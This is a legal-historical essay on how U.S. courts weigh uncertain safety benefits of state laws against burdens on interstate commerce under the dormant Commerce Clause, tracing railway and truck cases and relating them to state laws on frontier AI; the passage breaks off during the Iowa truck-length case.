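# How courts weigh uncertain safety benefits of state laws against burdens on interstate commerce, and what this means for frontier AI laws

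## When can a court strike down a state safety law for burdening other states?

The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule of American constitutional law under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against trade with other states or burden it too heavily. It is called dormant because it applies even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. States have broad authority, known as the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their people. But a safety law in one state often changes what firms do in the other forty-nine, and the people who bear the burden there had no vote on it. The doctrine lets them challenge such a law in court. The cases have never fully settled how far a judge applying it may examine whether the law makes anyone safer.

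### A power for Congress and a limit on the states

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States" but does not expressly limit what states may do. Judges gradually inferred those limits. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall saw "great force" in the argument that the clause by itself bars some state laws, though he accepted that states would keep passing inspection, quarantine and health laws with considerable influence on commerce elsewhere. By 1880 the Court was holding that a state may not build up its own commerce by burdening the industry of other states, whether or not Congress had legislated on the matter. Justice Neil Gorsuch retraced this history in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a Supreme Court decision about a California pork law.

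The case for inferring such a limit rests mostly on what the framers were trying to fix. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, states obstructed the shipment of one another's goods. Delegates met at Annapolis in 1786 to address the problem and called for the Philadelphia Convention, which wrote the present Constitution the next summer. Justice Samuel Alito recounted this history for a seven-justice majority in the Supreme Court's *Tennessee Wine and Spirits Retailers Assn. v. Thomas* (2019). He wrote that when the Philadelphia delegates discussed a power over interstate commerce, they almost always discussed it as a way to remove state trade barriers. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist*, the essays urging ratification, that protectionism could set the states against each other, and he praised a free national market. James Madison made a similar case.

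That explains why someone should police the states, but not why judges should do it. Alito's answer was that Congress could hardly pass a statute against every protectionist measure a state or town adopts. A discussion of state AI laws in Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, similarly argues that states can help themselves at others' expense in ways Congress has little capacity to spot and remedy.

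Some justices have never accepted this doctrine. Clarence Thomas has written that it has no basis in the constitutional text and is close to unworkable, and other critics would move the ban on protectionism to a different clause, such as the one that forbids states to tax imports. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, an article named after the case, the law professor Brannon Denning (2023) points out that even Thomas joined the part of the *Ross* opinion that put the ban on discrimination at the doctrine's "very core". So the ban on protectionism looks secure. The live disputes are about laws that treat everyone alike but still burden outsiders heavily, which include most safety laws.

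### Discrimination against outsiders

A state law discriminates when it favours locals over outsiders. Massachusetts, for example, charged dealers for the milk they sold in the state and gave all of the money to Massachusetts dairy farmers, although most of the milk came from other states. The state's highest court upheld the scheme as even-handed, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *West Lynn Creamery, Inc. v. Healy* (1994) as a barrier much like a tariff.

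Once a challenger shows that a state law discriminates against interstate commerce, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose. The state will usually fail if a neutral rule would have served that purpose.

A state cannot avoid this just by invoking safety. Tennessee required anyone seeking a first licence for a liquor store to have lived in the state for two years, and its legislature had declared that the "health, safety and welfare" of Tennesseans required close control over who ran these stores. The Supreme Court applied a more forgiving standard than usual because the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states extra room to regulate alcohol. It still struck down the rule, finding no evidence that requiring residency would lead stores to sell more responsibly. It also listed neutral alternatives: background investigations, inspections,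 audits, better staff training, and a cap on the number of licences.

### Undue burden and the Pike test

When a state law treats in-state and out-of-state interests alike, courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). The company in that case grew cantaloupes of exceptional quality at Parker, Arizona, on arid land it had spent more than $3 million turning into fields. It had no packing shed there, so it sent the melons in bulk to its sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away, and shipped them onward in boxes bearing the name of a California packer. In 1968 an Arizona official, acting under a statute against deceptive packaging, barred the company from sending melons out of the state unless it packed them first. To comply, the company would have had to spend about $200,000 and many months building a packing plant, and a crop worth $700,000 was about to spoil.

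Justice Potter Stewart presented his test as a summary of how courts had decided earlier cases. If a state law regulates even-handedly, serves a legitimate local public interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, a court will uphold it unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Stewart added that the burden a court will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate commerce.

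Arizona lost under this test. The melons were good, California required the same standard containers, and nobody was deceiving anyone. Arizona wanted buyers to know that such fine fruit came from the state, so that its other growers could share the credit. Stewart called that interest "minimal at best". He also cared more about the kind of burden than its size. The Supreme Court had long distrusted laws that make a firm do work inside the state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere, and had treated them as almost automatically invalid.

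The wording of the test favours the state in two ways. "Putative" means supposed, so on its face the test refers to the benefit a law is meant to bring, whether or not anyone has shown that it does. And the burden on commerce must be *clearly* excessive, so a challenger who proves only that the burden and the benefits are about even should lose. The challenger carries the burden of proof, whereas in a discrimination case the state carries it once discrimination is shown.

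*Pike* gives almost no help, though, in weighing a disputed benefit. The two sides had agreed on the facts. The benefit to Arizona, protecting the reputation of its melons, was small, but nobody had to estimate how likely it was. Stewart also noted that Arizona's rule did not concern safety, where courts had long accepted local regulation. Judges have since had to apply the formula best known from *Pike* to contested predictions of death and injury.

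By Denning's count, a solid majority of the justices who decided *Ross* still accept balancing a state law's burdens against its benefits as a test in its own right, not merely as a way to detect hidden protectionism. But they disagree on how to do it. Some require the challenger to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before they will consider the law's benefits.

### Extraterritoriality

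A challenger can also object to where a law operates, regardless of how much it costs. The idea goes back to *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), a case about a New York law that barred the sale of out-of-state milk if the dealer had paid the farmer less than New York's minimum price. Justice Benjamin Cardozo objected that New York was projecting its legislation into Vermont. The Court greatly broadened this objection over the following decades. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the critical question was whether a law's practical effect is to control conduct beyond the state's borders.

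Taken literally, that would make a great many ordinary laws unconstitutional. As Denning recounts, a federal court in New York relied largely on this reasoning in 1997 to strike down a state law about sending obscene material to minors over the internet. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes replied that the same logic would invalidate nearly every state rule on internet communication.

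In *Ross* all nine justices declined to read the older cases as a near-automatic ban on laws with effects in other states. Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court that many state laws, "maybe most", have such effects. He noted that income taxes lead people to move and that environmental rules affect where companies build factories. He read the milk and beer cases as being about protectionism. Denning concludes that extraterritoriality is no longer a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause.

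However, Gorsuch used a footnote to distinguish a 1982 case, *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*, about an Illinois securities law that directly regulated transactions taking place wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. He did not say that such a law would be valid, and he left open whether the objection to it comes from the Commerce Clause or from some broader limit on a state's territorial authority. The objection does not apply to a law that covers only goods sold inside the state, but it might apply to one that governs what a company does in another state, with no sale or other link to the state that passed the law.

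### What Congress can change

Congress normally cannot overrule the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution, but it can permit state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. The doctrine applies only where Congress has not used its own power over the matter.

Congress can permit state laws that courts would otherwise strike down, as it did with liquor. In the late nineteenth century, a number of states banned making and selling alcohol. The Supreme Court held that states could not regulate liquor from another state while it remained in its original package, so residents of dry states kept drinking imported liquor. The Court struck down two Iowa statutes on this reasoning, in 1888 and 1890. Congress then passed the Wilson Act of 1890, which made incoming liquor subject "upon arrival" to the same restrictions as liquor produced locally. The Court read "arrival"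 narrowly, to mean delivery to the customer, and Congress had to pass another statute in 1913 to close the gap. Courts now require Congress to make this kind of permission unmistakably clear.

Congress can also displace state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would allow. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when federal regulation fills a whole field, as the Court has held for nuclear safety and locomotive equipment, or when state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists if a company cannot comply with both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress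 set out to achieve. In every type, the purpose of Congress is the "ultimate touchstone", and judges sometimes, though not consistently, start by presuming that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers.

An Open Casebook chapter describes the dormant Commerce Clause as, in a sense, a form of implied preemption. The two are similar in that a state law gives way to a national interest in commerce. But a court deciding a preemption claim interprets a federal enactment, and if that enactment validly displaces the state law, the number of lives the state law would have saved is irrelevant. Under the Pike test, the court has no federal enactment to interpret and compares the state law's benefits with its burden on interstate commerce, so a company that loses on one ground can still win on the other.

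### Three things "speculative" can mean

Companies that challenge a safety law often call its benefits speculative. The word can refer to at least three separate doubts, which require different evidence.

A safety law has an *unproven effect* when the hazard is real but it is unclear whether the law reduces it. For example, nobody disputes that drivers hit cyclists at night, but people might dispute whether requiring a second rear lamp on every bicycle prevents any of those collisions. Tennessee's residency rule had the same weakness, because alcohol plainly does harm but the state could not show that requiring residency reduced it. Data can often settle this kind of doubt, since researchers can compare places with and without the rule, or the years before and after it.

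The opposite problem arises when a rule requires homeowners to strap their water heaters to the wall in a region with no recorded earthquake. An engineer can show on a test rig that the straps hold, but nobody can show that an earthquake will happen. This is an *uncertain hazard*. A lack of past harm is weak evidence either way here, because a rare or new danger leaves little or no record, and better data may not be available until an earthquake occurs.

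A safety law has *limited reach* when much of the danger comes from people the state can't regulate. Such a law may do little to reduce harm, even if the hazard is real and the measure works against it. A household that empties every bucket of standing water in its yard kills mosquito larvae, but it may be bitten about as often as before if its neighbours keep ponds. The dry states had this problem with liquor from nearby states, because the Court's own doctrine kept them from regulating imported bottles. The useful evidence is how much of the danger comes from people the state can regulate, and whether other states are likely to adopt the same rule.

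A rough formula shows how the doubts combine:

expected benefit = size of the loss × chance that it happens × share of the risk within the state's reach × fraction of that share the rule removes

In an invented example, if a $1 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a rule can reach half of that risk and removes a tenth of that half, the expected benefit is $500,000. The benefit is well above zero even though every factor after the first is small or partial, and it would be zero only if one of the factors were zero. Calling a benefit speculative leaves unclear which factor is in doubt, and whether that factor is thought to be low or is unknown.

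State laws meant to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe face all three doubts: the catastrophe may never happen, the precautions may not prevent it, and developers outside the state's control could cause it anyway. The classic truck and train cases are mainly about whether the precautions worked, since trucks and trains do crash. A challenger who cites those cases against an AI law would still have to explain why courts should demand the same proof for a harm that has never happened.

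## Why did limits on train length fall while rules on crew size survived?

The Supreme Court had to deal with unproven safety benefits early on, in cases about railway laws. Trains clearly killed and injured people, but railroads and their workers disagreed about whether shorter trains or larger crews would reduce the harm. The Court struck down Arizona's limit on train length in 1945 but upheld Arkansas's rules on crew size in 1968. In both cases a trial court had heard the evidence and sided with the railroads, so the strength of the safety evidence can explain only part of the difference.

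### The truck case of 1938

The U.S. Supreme Court had recently told judges to leave such disputes to legislatures, in *South Carolina State Highway Department v. Barnwell Bros.* (1938). That case challenged a law that banned trucks from South Carolina's highways if they were wider than 90 inches or weighed more than 20,000 pounds when loaded. Truckers and shippers sued, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads and interstate trucking, joined them. Some railroads, which competed with trucks for freight, joined the state's side.

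The trial judges found little to support the law. Between 85 and 90 percent of the trucks in interstate traffic were 96 inches wide and weighed more than 10 tons loaded. Every other state allowed that width, and only four others had a weight limit as low as South Carolina's. The judges also found that wear on a concrete road depends on the load on each wheel or axle, not on the truck's total weight. They concluded that the weight limit had no reasonable relation to public safety and barred the state from enforcing it against interstate trucks on its main concrete roads.

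The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that a judge should presume the legislature knew of facts that supported its choice, and should read the trial record only to see whether the choice could have a rational basis. Legislators should settle any question that was "fairly debatable", so the trial judges' findings about axles and concrete hardly mattered. In *South Carolina State Highway Dept. v. Barnwell Bros*, an edited version of the opinion for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) call this approach minimal scrutiny.

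Stone gave two reasons for trusting the state. South Carolina built, owned and maintained its roads, so it had an unusually direct interest in how people used them. The limits also applied to many local shippers, who could complain to their own legislators, and Stone thought this protected outsiders from abuse. Gillman and colleagues ask students whether the decision can be reconciled with the Court's ruling on trains seven years later.

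### Arizona's limit on train length

Stone, by then Chief Justice, also wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945). Since 1912 Arizona had prohibited passenger trains of more than 14 cars and freight trains of more than 70. In 1940 the state sued the Southern Pacific railroad for running one train of each kind over the limit. The company admitted this but argued that the law was unconstitutional. The trial judge heard five and a half months of evidence, which filled about 3,000 printed pages, and ruled for the railroad. Arizona's highest court reversed without overturning the judge's findings. It reasoned, much as Stone had in 1938, that if a law bore a reasonable relation to safety, the legislature should decide whether it was a good idea.

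The burden on interstate traffic was large. About 93 percent of Arizona's freight traffic and 95 percent of its passenger traffic was interstate. Long trains were standard on main lines elsewhere. On Southern Pacific's comparable route through Utah and Nevada, between 66 and 85 percent of freight trains in 1939 had more than 70 cars. To comply in Arizona, the company ran 4,304 extra freight trains in 1938, or 30 percent more than it otherwise needed. The law cost the two railroads that crossed the state about $1 million a year.

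Arizona's limit also changed how trains ran in other states. Railroads broke up long freight trains at the California border and in New Mexico, then put them back together after crossing Arizona. Starting a newly assembled train from the New Mexico yard nearest the border was often impractical, so the limit governed freight traffic as far east as El Paso, Texas. It often set the length of passenger trains from Los Angeles to El Paso.

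Arizona's law alone disrupted rail traffic, but Stone also worried about what would happen if more states set limits. Since 1920, state legislators had introduced 164 bills on train length, with freight limits ranging from 50 to 125 cars. If all of them had passed, a freight train from Nebraska to California might have faced a limit of 65 cars in Colorado, 75 in New Mexico, 70 in Arizona and 74 in California. This patchwork was mostly hypothetical, since legislatures had passed only three of the bills and courts had struck down two of those laws. By 1945, only Arizona and Oklahoma were enforcing a limit.

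### Two safety effects that pull in opposite directions

Arizona's safety argument was about slack action, the free movement between coupled cars. Railroads couple cars loosely, partly so that a locomotive can start a heavy train one car at a time. Cars with shock-absorbing gear may have six or seven inches of slack between them. At six inches a coupling, a 70-car train has about 35 feet of slack and a 140-car train about 70 feet. When the train starts or stops, this slack can jolt the rear cars hard enough to injure workers, most often those in the caboose.

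The railroad replied that shorter trains mean more trains, and that each extra train can cause accidents when it passes over road crossings, meets other trains or is switched. The trial judge agreed, and the national figures made the argument plausible. In 1939, slack action caused 399 casualties nationwide, three of them fatal, while accidents at road crossings killed 1,398 people and injured 3,999. A rise of about 7 percent in crossing casualties would therefore cancel out the benefit of preventing every slack accident in the country.

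The trial judge also compared Arizona with Nevada, which had about the same amount of traffic and no limit on train length. Slack accidents were about equally frequent in both states. That is fairly good evidence against the law, which was supposed to reduce slack accidents.

The evidence that the limit made railways more dangerous was weaker. From 1930 to 1940, freight operations in Arizona killed or injured 18.10 employees per hundred million car-miles, 41 percent more than the 12.84 in New Mexico, which had no limit. But Arizona's rate was also 26 percent higher per train-mile, at 10.03 per million against 7.97. If the limit had raised casualties only by putting more trains on the tracks, as the simplest version of the railroad's argument went, each train should have been about as safe as before.

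The same figures imply that freight trains averaged about 55 cars in Arizona and 62 in New Mexico. Moving the same number of cars in the shorter trains takes only about 12 percent more train-miles, so most of the gap in casualties must have some other cause. The law also caused extra switching and more frequent meetings between trains, which might explain some of the gap. Terrain or the way the railroads ran their lines in each state might also explain some of it. We can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

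Stone also noted that between 1923–1928 and 1935–1940, the accident rate among Southern Pacific's employees fell by 52 percent in Arizona and 71 percent in Nevada. Arizona passed its limit in 1912, before both periods, so these figures don't measure how accidents changed when the limit took effect. The rate may have fallen more in Nevada because the company ran longer trains there, or because it made other improvements there first.

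Stone asked whether the limit's *total* effect on safety was so "slight or problematical" that it could not outweigh the national interest in unobstructed rail traffic, so he did not need to prove that the limit caused deaths. He concluded that the law gave "at most slight and dubious advantage, if any". The evidence supports that conclusion much better than it supports the trial judge's stronger finding that the law made trains more dangerous.

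Stone's focus on the total effect was also better than asking only whether a law reduces the hazard it names, because a precaution can reduce one risk and increase another by more. In the rough formula for expected benefit, the fraction of the risk that such a rule removes would be negative once every kind of accident is counted.

### Who should judge the facts

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the legislature should decide whether long trains were dangerous enough to ban. Lawyers now call such questions legislative facts, meaning general facts about the world on which a law rests, as opposed to the facts of one dispute. The railroad had admitted breaking the law, so its conduct was not in dispute. Black said the trial court had acted as a "super-legislature" by spending months deciding whether Arizona's legislature and voters had been wrong about trains in 1912, or whether conditions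 had changed since.

Black also questioned how the trial judge had reached his findings. The judge had adopted 148 printed pages of them from a draft the railroad submitted. Black accepted that some evidence supported the railroad, but he thought there was just as much against it. In 1937 a United States Senate committee had held hearings on the same dispute and unanimously recommended a bill to limit trains to 70 cars nationwide. The Senate passed the bill, but a House committee never sent it to a vote. Black noted that the railroads had not asked Congress during those debates to override Arizona's law, although Congress plainly had the power to do so.

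He also argued that if more trains meant more collisions with cars at crossings, a legislature could require safer crossings. In his view, the supposed burden on commerce was only financial, because nobody had shown that railroads couldn't run short trains just as quickly if they spent enough.

The Senate committee's conclusion is Black's best evidence that the facts were still debatable. His answer on crossings is weaker, because a state that could make its crossings safer may not do so, and people would be exposed to the extra trains until it did. Stone also objected to leaving the matter to Arizona because many of the people who bore the cost had no vote there. That objection doesn't apply to Congress, which represents everyone affected. Congress had considered the issue and not acted, which Black took as a deliberate choice to leave the states free to limit train length.

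Justice William O. Douglas also dissented. He agreed that a court might have to look closely at the facts in an extreme case, such as a state law that banned hauling more than one freight car at a time. But he thought a safety law deserved a presumption of validity, and he did not think the railroad's evidence had overcome it. He would have given more weight to the judgment of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission suspended state train limits in 1942, during the war, but its order did not cover the trains in this case.

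### Arkansas's rules on crew size

Arkansas passed two "full-crew" laws, in 1907 and 1913. The first required a crew of at least six on freight trains of 25 cars or more: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The second required six-man crews for switching, the work of moving cars around a yard, when it took trains across public crossings in cities. Railroads with short lines were exempt from both. Railroads challenged the laws repeatedly, mostly arguing that the third brakeman and the third switching helper had no work to do.

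The first challenge failed at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railway Company v. State of Arkansas* (1911). The company had run its trains with two brakemen. It argued that the engineer could now stop a train with air brakes and that, with automatic couplers, brakemen no longer had to go between the cars. Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that there was "some room for controversy" about whether the law was necessary. But he held that a court could not for that reason strike down a safety law that had a real relation to its purpose and was not arbitrary.

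The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to switching crews in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & S. Ry. Co. v. Arkansas* (1916). A third railroad lost in *Missouri Pacific R. Co. v. Norwood* (1931) because its complaint alleged no facts that distinguished its case from the first two. The railroad was later allowed to argue that railway equipment had changed. The trial court agreed that much had changed, but not enough to invalidate the laws, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1933.

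By the 1960s the railroads had a better case against crew-size laws. Diesel locomotives had replaced steam engines, so firemen had no fire to tend. In 1963 Congress sent the national dispute over crew size to arbitration, and the arbitrators allowed railroads to remove firemen from 90 percent of diesel freight and yard crews. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), three judges of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas considered whether the state could still require six-man crews.

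The judges found overwhelming evidence that the fireman and the third brakeman or helper had, in general, stopped doing significant safety work by the mid-1950s. Railroads elsewhere in the country ran freight trains safely with five men or fewer, and none of the states bordering Arkansas had a crew law that affected these railroads. Even inside Arkansas, 17 short-line railroads used crews of two to six and seemed to have no safety problems. The judges allowed that an extra lookout might add some safety, but they called any such gain "negligible and speculative and not worth the cost".

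The statistics were less clear. From 1964 to 1966, while railroads were cutting crews, accidents rose and casualties fell. Both trends had begun before the cuts, and the judges said it would be "pure speculation" to link crew size to the rise in accidents. The cost was also uncertain. The railroads put it at $7.6 million a year, but this was the total wages of the extra men, without subtracting what the railroads would spend if they cut them, such as more overtime and special pay for engineers who worked without a fireman. The judges assumed the net cost would still be very heavy.

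In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both laws. Black, writing for the Court, emphasised that the evidence conflicted. Many railroad workers had testified about particular incidents, such as a fireman on lookout helping to avert a serious accident. Even the arbitrators the railroads relied on had rejected the claim that firemen did no useful work, and they wanted firemen kept on some trains to prevent excessive danger. Many engines in Arkansas also lacked a fully working dead-man control, a device that stops a train if the engineer collapses.

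Black held that the trial judges had no authority to resolve this conflict against the legislature, or to reject its view for lack of convincing statistics. He added that the judges could not put a dollar value on the extra safety and compare it with what the railroads spent. He said elected representatives should decide how much society pays for safer railways. In 1958, Arkansas voters had decisively rejected a proposal to repeal the laws.

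### Why the results differed

One explanation is that the Arizona law had a worse safety record. The Arizona judge found that the train limit caused more accidents than it prevented, while the Arkansas judges found only that the crew laws did little or nothing for safety. A state that values safety highly enough might accept a burden on commerce in return for a small safety benefit, but this can't justify a law that makes people less safe.

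But the two cases were more alike at trial than they look on appeal. Both trial courts heard conflicting evidence and decided in favour of one side. Stone accepted the trial court's conclusion in 1945, while Black emphasised the conflict in 1968. Black had also considered the Arizona evidence conflicting in 1945. Whether evidence counts as conflicting therefore depends partly on how willing appeal judges are to let a trial court settle the matter.

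The kind of burden explains more. Arkansas's laws required a railroad to add men at the border and let them off on the other side, but the train could otherwise continue unchanged, whereas Arizona's law required the railroad to split the train. Stone relied on this difference in 1945 when he distinguished the earlier crew cases, writing that those laws had "involved no wasted use of facilities". Black quoted the same passage in 1968. On this view, the amount of money matters much less. The railroads claimed that Arkansas's laws, which survived, cost them $7.6 million a year, far more than the $1 million in Arizona, even allowing for inflation and for the costs the railroads had left out.

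Stone also cited *Seaboard Air Line Railway v. Blackwell* (1917), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made trains slow almost to a stop at road crossings. The law added more than six hours to a 123-mile journey. Slowing a train at a crossing seems much more likely to prevent collisions than adding a third brakeman, but the delay still outweighed the state's interest in safety. Together, these cases suggest that the Court could strike down a law that plausibly improved safety if it severely obstructed commerce, even though it upheld laws with doubtful benefits that obstructed little.

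The truck case doesn't fit this pattern well. A railroad can split a long train at the border, but a trucking company can't make a 96-inch truck six inches narrower, so South Carolina's law obstructed through traffic at least as much as Arizona's did. Stone justified the different result by saying that states own their highways and have far more control over them than over railroads. That may explain why the Court upheld the law, but ownership of the roads doesn't affect how much the law burdened commerce or whether it made anyone safer. From 1959 on, the Court struck down several truck laws even though the states owned those roads too.

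Black's refusal to trade money against lives is a less convincing explanation of the split. Stone never had to make that trade in 1945, because he thought the limit on train length did little or nothing for safety. In 1968, Black wrote only that the Court could not balance money against lives "on this showing", and the railroads had given it no meaningful estimate of the net cost. He also quoted a 1959 opinion in which the Court said cost might matter in some cases.

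The Court's membership may also have mattered. Black and Douglas were the only justices from 1945 still serving in 1968, and Black was now writing for the majority. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the crew laws had won three times before Black joined the Court, and Stone's opinion striking down the train limit had approved those decisions.

### Newer evidence on long trains

Researchers have since reexamined whether running fewer, longer trains is safer overall. *The Relationship Between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment* (Madsen, Dillon and colleagues, 2024) used federal accident records from 2013 to 2022 to estimate how the odds of a derailment change with train length. The estimated odds were 11 percent higher with 100-car trains than with 50-car trains, and 24 percent higher with 200-car trains than with 50-car trains. These estimates account for railroads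 needing fewer trains when each one is longer.

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2024) reached a compatible view in *Long Freight Trains*, a congressionally requested study of trains longer than 7,500 feet. The committee was especially concerned about long trains that mix different types of car, because they are harder to assemble and handle safely. It recommended that federal regulators require railroads to address those risks.

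The Arizona judge was persuaded that any harm from longer trains was more than offset by the accidents avoided through running fewer of them. Modern estimates suggest that longer trains lead to more derailments, even after accounting for the smaller number of trains. But the estimates don't show that Arizona's law saved lives. They leave out collisions at road crossings, which killed far more people than slack action did in 1939 and which shorter trains would probably still make more common. Cars, brakes and locomotives have also changed too much for anyone to safely apply a modern percentage to the trains of 1940.

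The new evidence gives reason to doubt the trial judge's confidence. After months of testimony, he concluded that any reduction in slack accidents was "substantially more than offset" by other accidents. Stone relied on his findings in an opinion that did not consider derailments separately. Stone's more cautious description of the safety gain as "dubious" fits the evidence better. But if the gain was merely dubious, the case against Arizona's law depended much more on how heavily it disrupted trains than on proof that it failed to protect anyone.

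## What evidence made truck safety rules fail?

Between 1959 and 1981 the Supreme Court struck down three state truck rules that states had defended as safety measures. In each case a trial court had first heard evidence on how the rule affected safety and how much it burdened interstate commerce. In the 1938 truck case Justice Stone had treated such evidence as almost irrelevant. By 1981 four justices were ready to decide a case on it, but no fifth justice joined their opinion.

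### Illinois's curved mudguards

In 1957 Illinois passed a law requiring trucks and trailers to have mudguards that curved around their rear wheels. Most trucks had a straight flap hanging behind the wheel, which was legal in at least 45 states. Interstate trucking companies sued, three federal trial judges ruled for them, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959).

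Illinois presented evidence that the curved guard kept debris out of the faces of passing drivers and off the windshields of vehicles behind. But the trial judges found it "conclusively shown" that the curved guard had no advantage over the straight flap. They also found rather convincing testimony that it created new hazards, because it trapped heat in the brake drum, which weakened the brakes, and could get knocked when a truck backed up and fall off on the highway.

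The guards cost $30 or more per vehicle. Each company in the case would have spent between $4,500 and $45,840 to equip its whole fleet, plus a substantial amount on upkeep.

Justice Douglas, who had dissented when the Court struck down Arizona's limit on train length, wrote that neither the cost of new equipment nor the dispute about safety was enough to strike down this law. On those grounds alone, he said, the Court would have had to uphold it under its earlier truck decisions.

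The deciding factor was a conflict with another state's law. Arkansas required straight flaps, so no trailer could legally enter both states without changing its mudguards. Fitting or removing a curved guard took two to four hours of labour. It also required welding, which would be extremely dangerous on a trailer full of explosives unless the crew unloaded it first.

The law also disrupted interlining, in which one trucking company hands a loaded trailer to another that serves a different area. A company that never drove in Illinois had no reason to buy curved guards, so a company that did drive there might have to refuse its trailers. Interlining made up more than 60 percent of the business of five of the six companies that sued. None of the six drove more than 7 percent of its miles in Illinois.

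Douglas allowed that a new safety device might be "so compelling" that the other states should adapt to it, but he called the showing for the mudguard "far too inconclusive" to justify so heavy a burden. The safety evidence therefore mattered, but only once the companies had shown a serious obstruction. Justice John Marshall Harlan II, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, put more weight on that evidence. He agreed with the result because the trial judges had found no safety advantage that could justify the burden.

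### Wisconsin's 55-foot limit

The next two cases were about doubles, 65-foot trucks in which a tractor pulls two short trailers. The usual alternative was a single, a 55-foot truck in which a tractor pulls one 40-foot trailer. Trucking companies liked doubles because they held more and because the two trailers could go to different places without anyone unloading them.

Wisconsin generally banned trucks longer than 55 feet unless they had a permit. Two companies, Raymond Motor Transportation and Consolidated Freightways, applied for permits to run doubles (trucks pulling two trailers) on interstate highways, and the state refused. They sued. The trial court told Wisconsin to list every justification for the refusal, and the state listed only highway safety.

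The companies then produced extensive safety evidence. A federal official testified that a five-year study of selected trucking companies had found fewer accidents, injuries and deaths per mile with doubles than with singles. Experts said doubles braked as well as singles, turned better and threw up less spray. Highway safety officials from 12 states that allowed doubles all thought them as safe as singles.

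Wisconsin offered almost no evidence in reply. Its expert testified that people in small vehicles are more likely to die in collisions with large trucks, but the study behind this did not separate singles from doubles, and the expert had no opinion on which was safer. The chairman of the state's highway commission would not say whether doubles were safe. He said the commission acted because it believed the public did not want more long trucks. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the state agreed that doubles had as good a safety record as other large vehicles.

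An officer of Consolidated estimated that the company spent more than $2 million a year adjusting to Wisconsin's rules. It kept a crew of drivers whose only job was to shuttle second trailers to and from the state line. It sent doubles to Seattle by routes as far south as Missouri, because Iowa also banned them. Raymond, a smaller company, estimated that it could save up to $165,000 a year in fuel and wages on its route between Chicago and Minneapolis.

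The trial court upheld the rule anyway. It reasoned that a 65-foot truck takes longer to pass than a 55-foot one, and it called the companies' costs "of no material consequence". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Raymond Motor Transportation, Inc. v. Rice* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the rule substantially burdened commerce and made no more than "the most speculative contribution to highway safety". The companies had presented uncontradicted evidence that the extra passing time posed no appreciable threat on four-lane divided highways.

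"Speculative" here meant that the rule's safety benefit was unproven, and the case for it was unusually weak. The companies had evidence that the rule did nothing for safety, and the state had only an argument about passing times, which that evidence had already rebutted.

Wisconsin's exemptions also weakened its claim that long trucks were dangerous. The state allowed double trailers for hauling milk from farms to processing plants. It gave Wisconsin factories permits to send long trucks to the state line, but refused permits to factories elsewhere that wanted to send long trucks across Wisconsin. Between 1973 and June 1975, it issued 43,900 permits for vehicles longer than 65 feet.

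Stone had trusted South Carolina's truck limits partly because local shippers bore them too. Powell also concluded that exempting local businesses removes much of that safeguard.

Powell called the holding narrow and left open what would happen if a state seriously defended its rule on safety grounds. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four of the eight justices, narrowed it further by saying that if safety justifications "are not illusory", the Court will not second-guess a legislature's judgment about how they compare with the burden on commerce. In his view, Wisconsin lost because it had failed to show any safety interest at all, so the Court had not weighed safety against money.

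### Iowa's ban on 65-foot doubles

Consolidated also sued Iowa, which did defend its rule. Iowa limited most trucks to 55 feet and doubles to 60. Every other state in the West and Midwest allowed 65-foot doubles on at least some highways, so Consolidated had to use smaller trucks in Iowa, pull the two trailers through separately, or drive around the state.

In *Consolidated Freightways Corp., Etc. v. Kassel* (1979), Chief Judge Stuart of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa heard 14 days of testimony and received hundreds of exhibits. He wrote that Iowa had made "an all out effort", but found that the 65-foot double was at least as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. None of the state's experts had testified that doubles were less safe overall, and a 1975 report by Iowa's transportation department had found them about as safe as the alternatives.

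The best statistics came from Consolidated, which had compared its singles and doubles on identical routes in 1978. Each type had covered 56 million miles.

| | 55-foot singles | 65-foot doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 106 |
| Injuries | 27 | 17 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

These numbers make a large difference in safety unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. If accidents happen independently, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 percent fewer accidents with doubles to about 40 percent more. There were too few deaths to support any conclusion about them.

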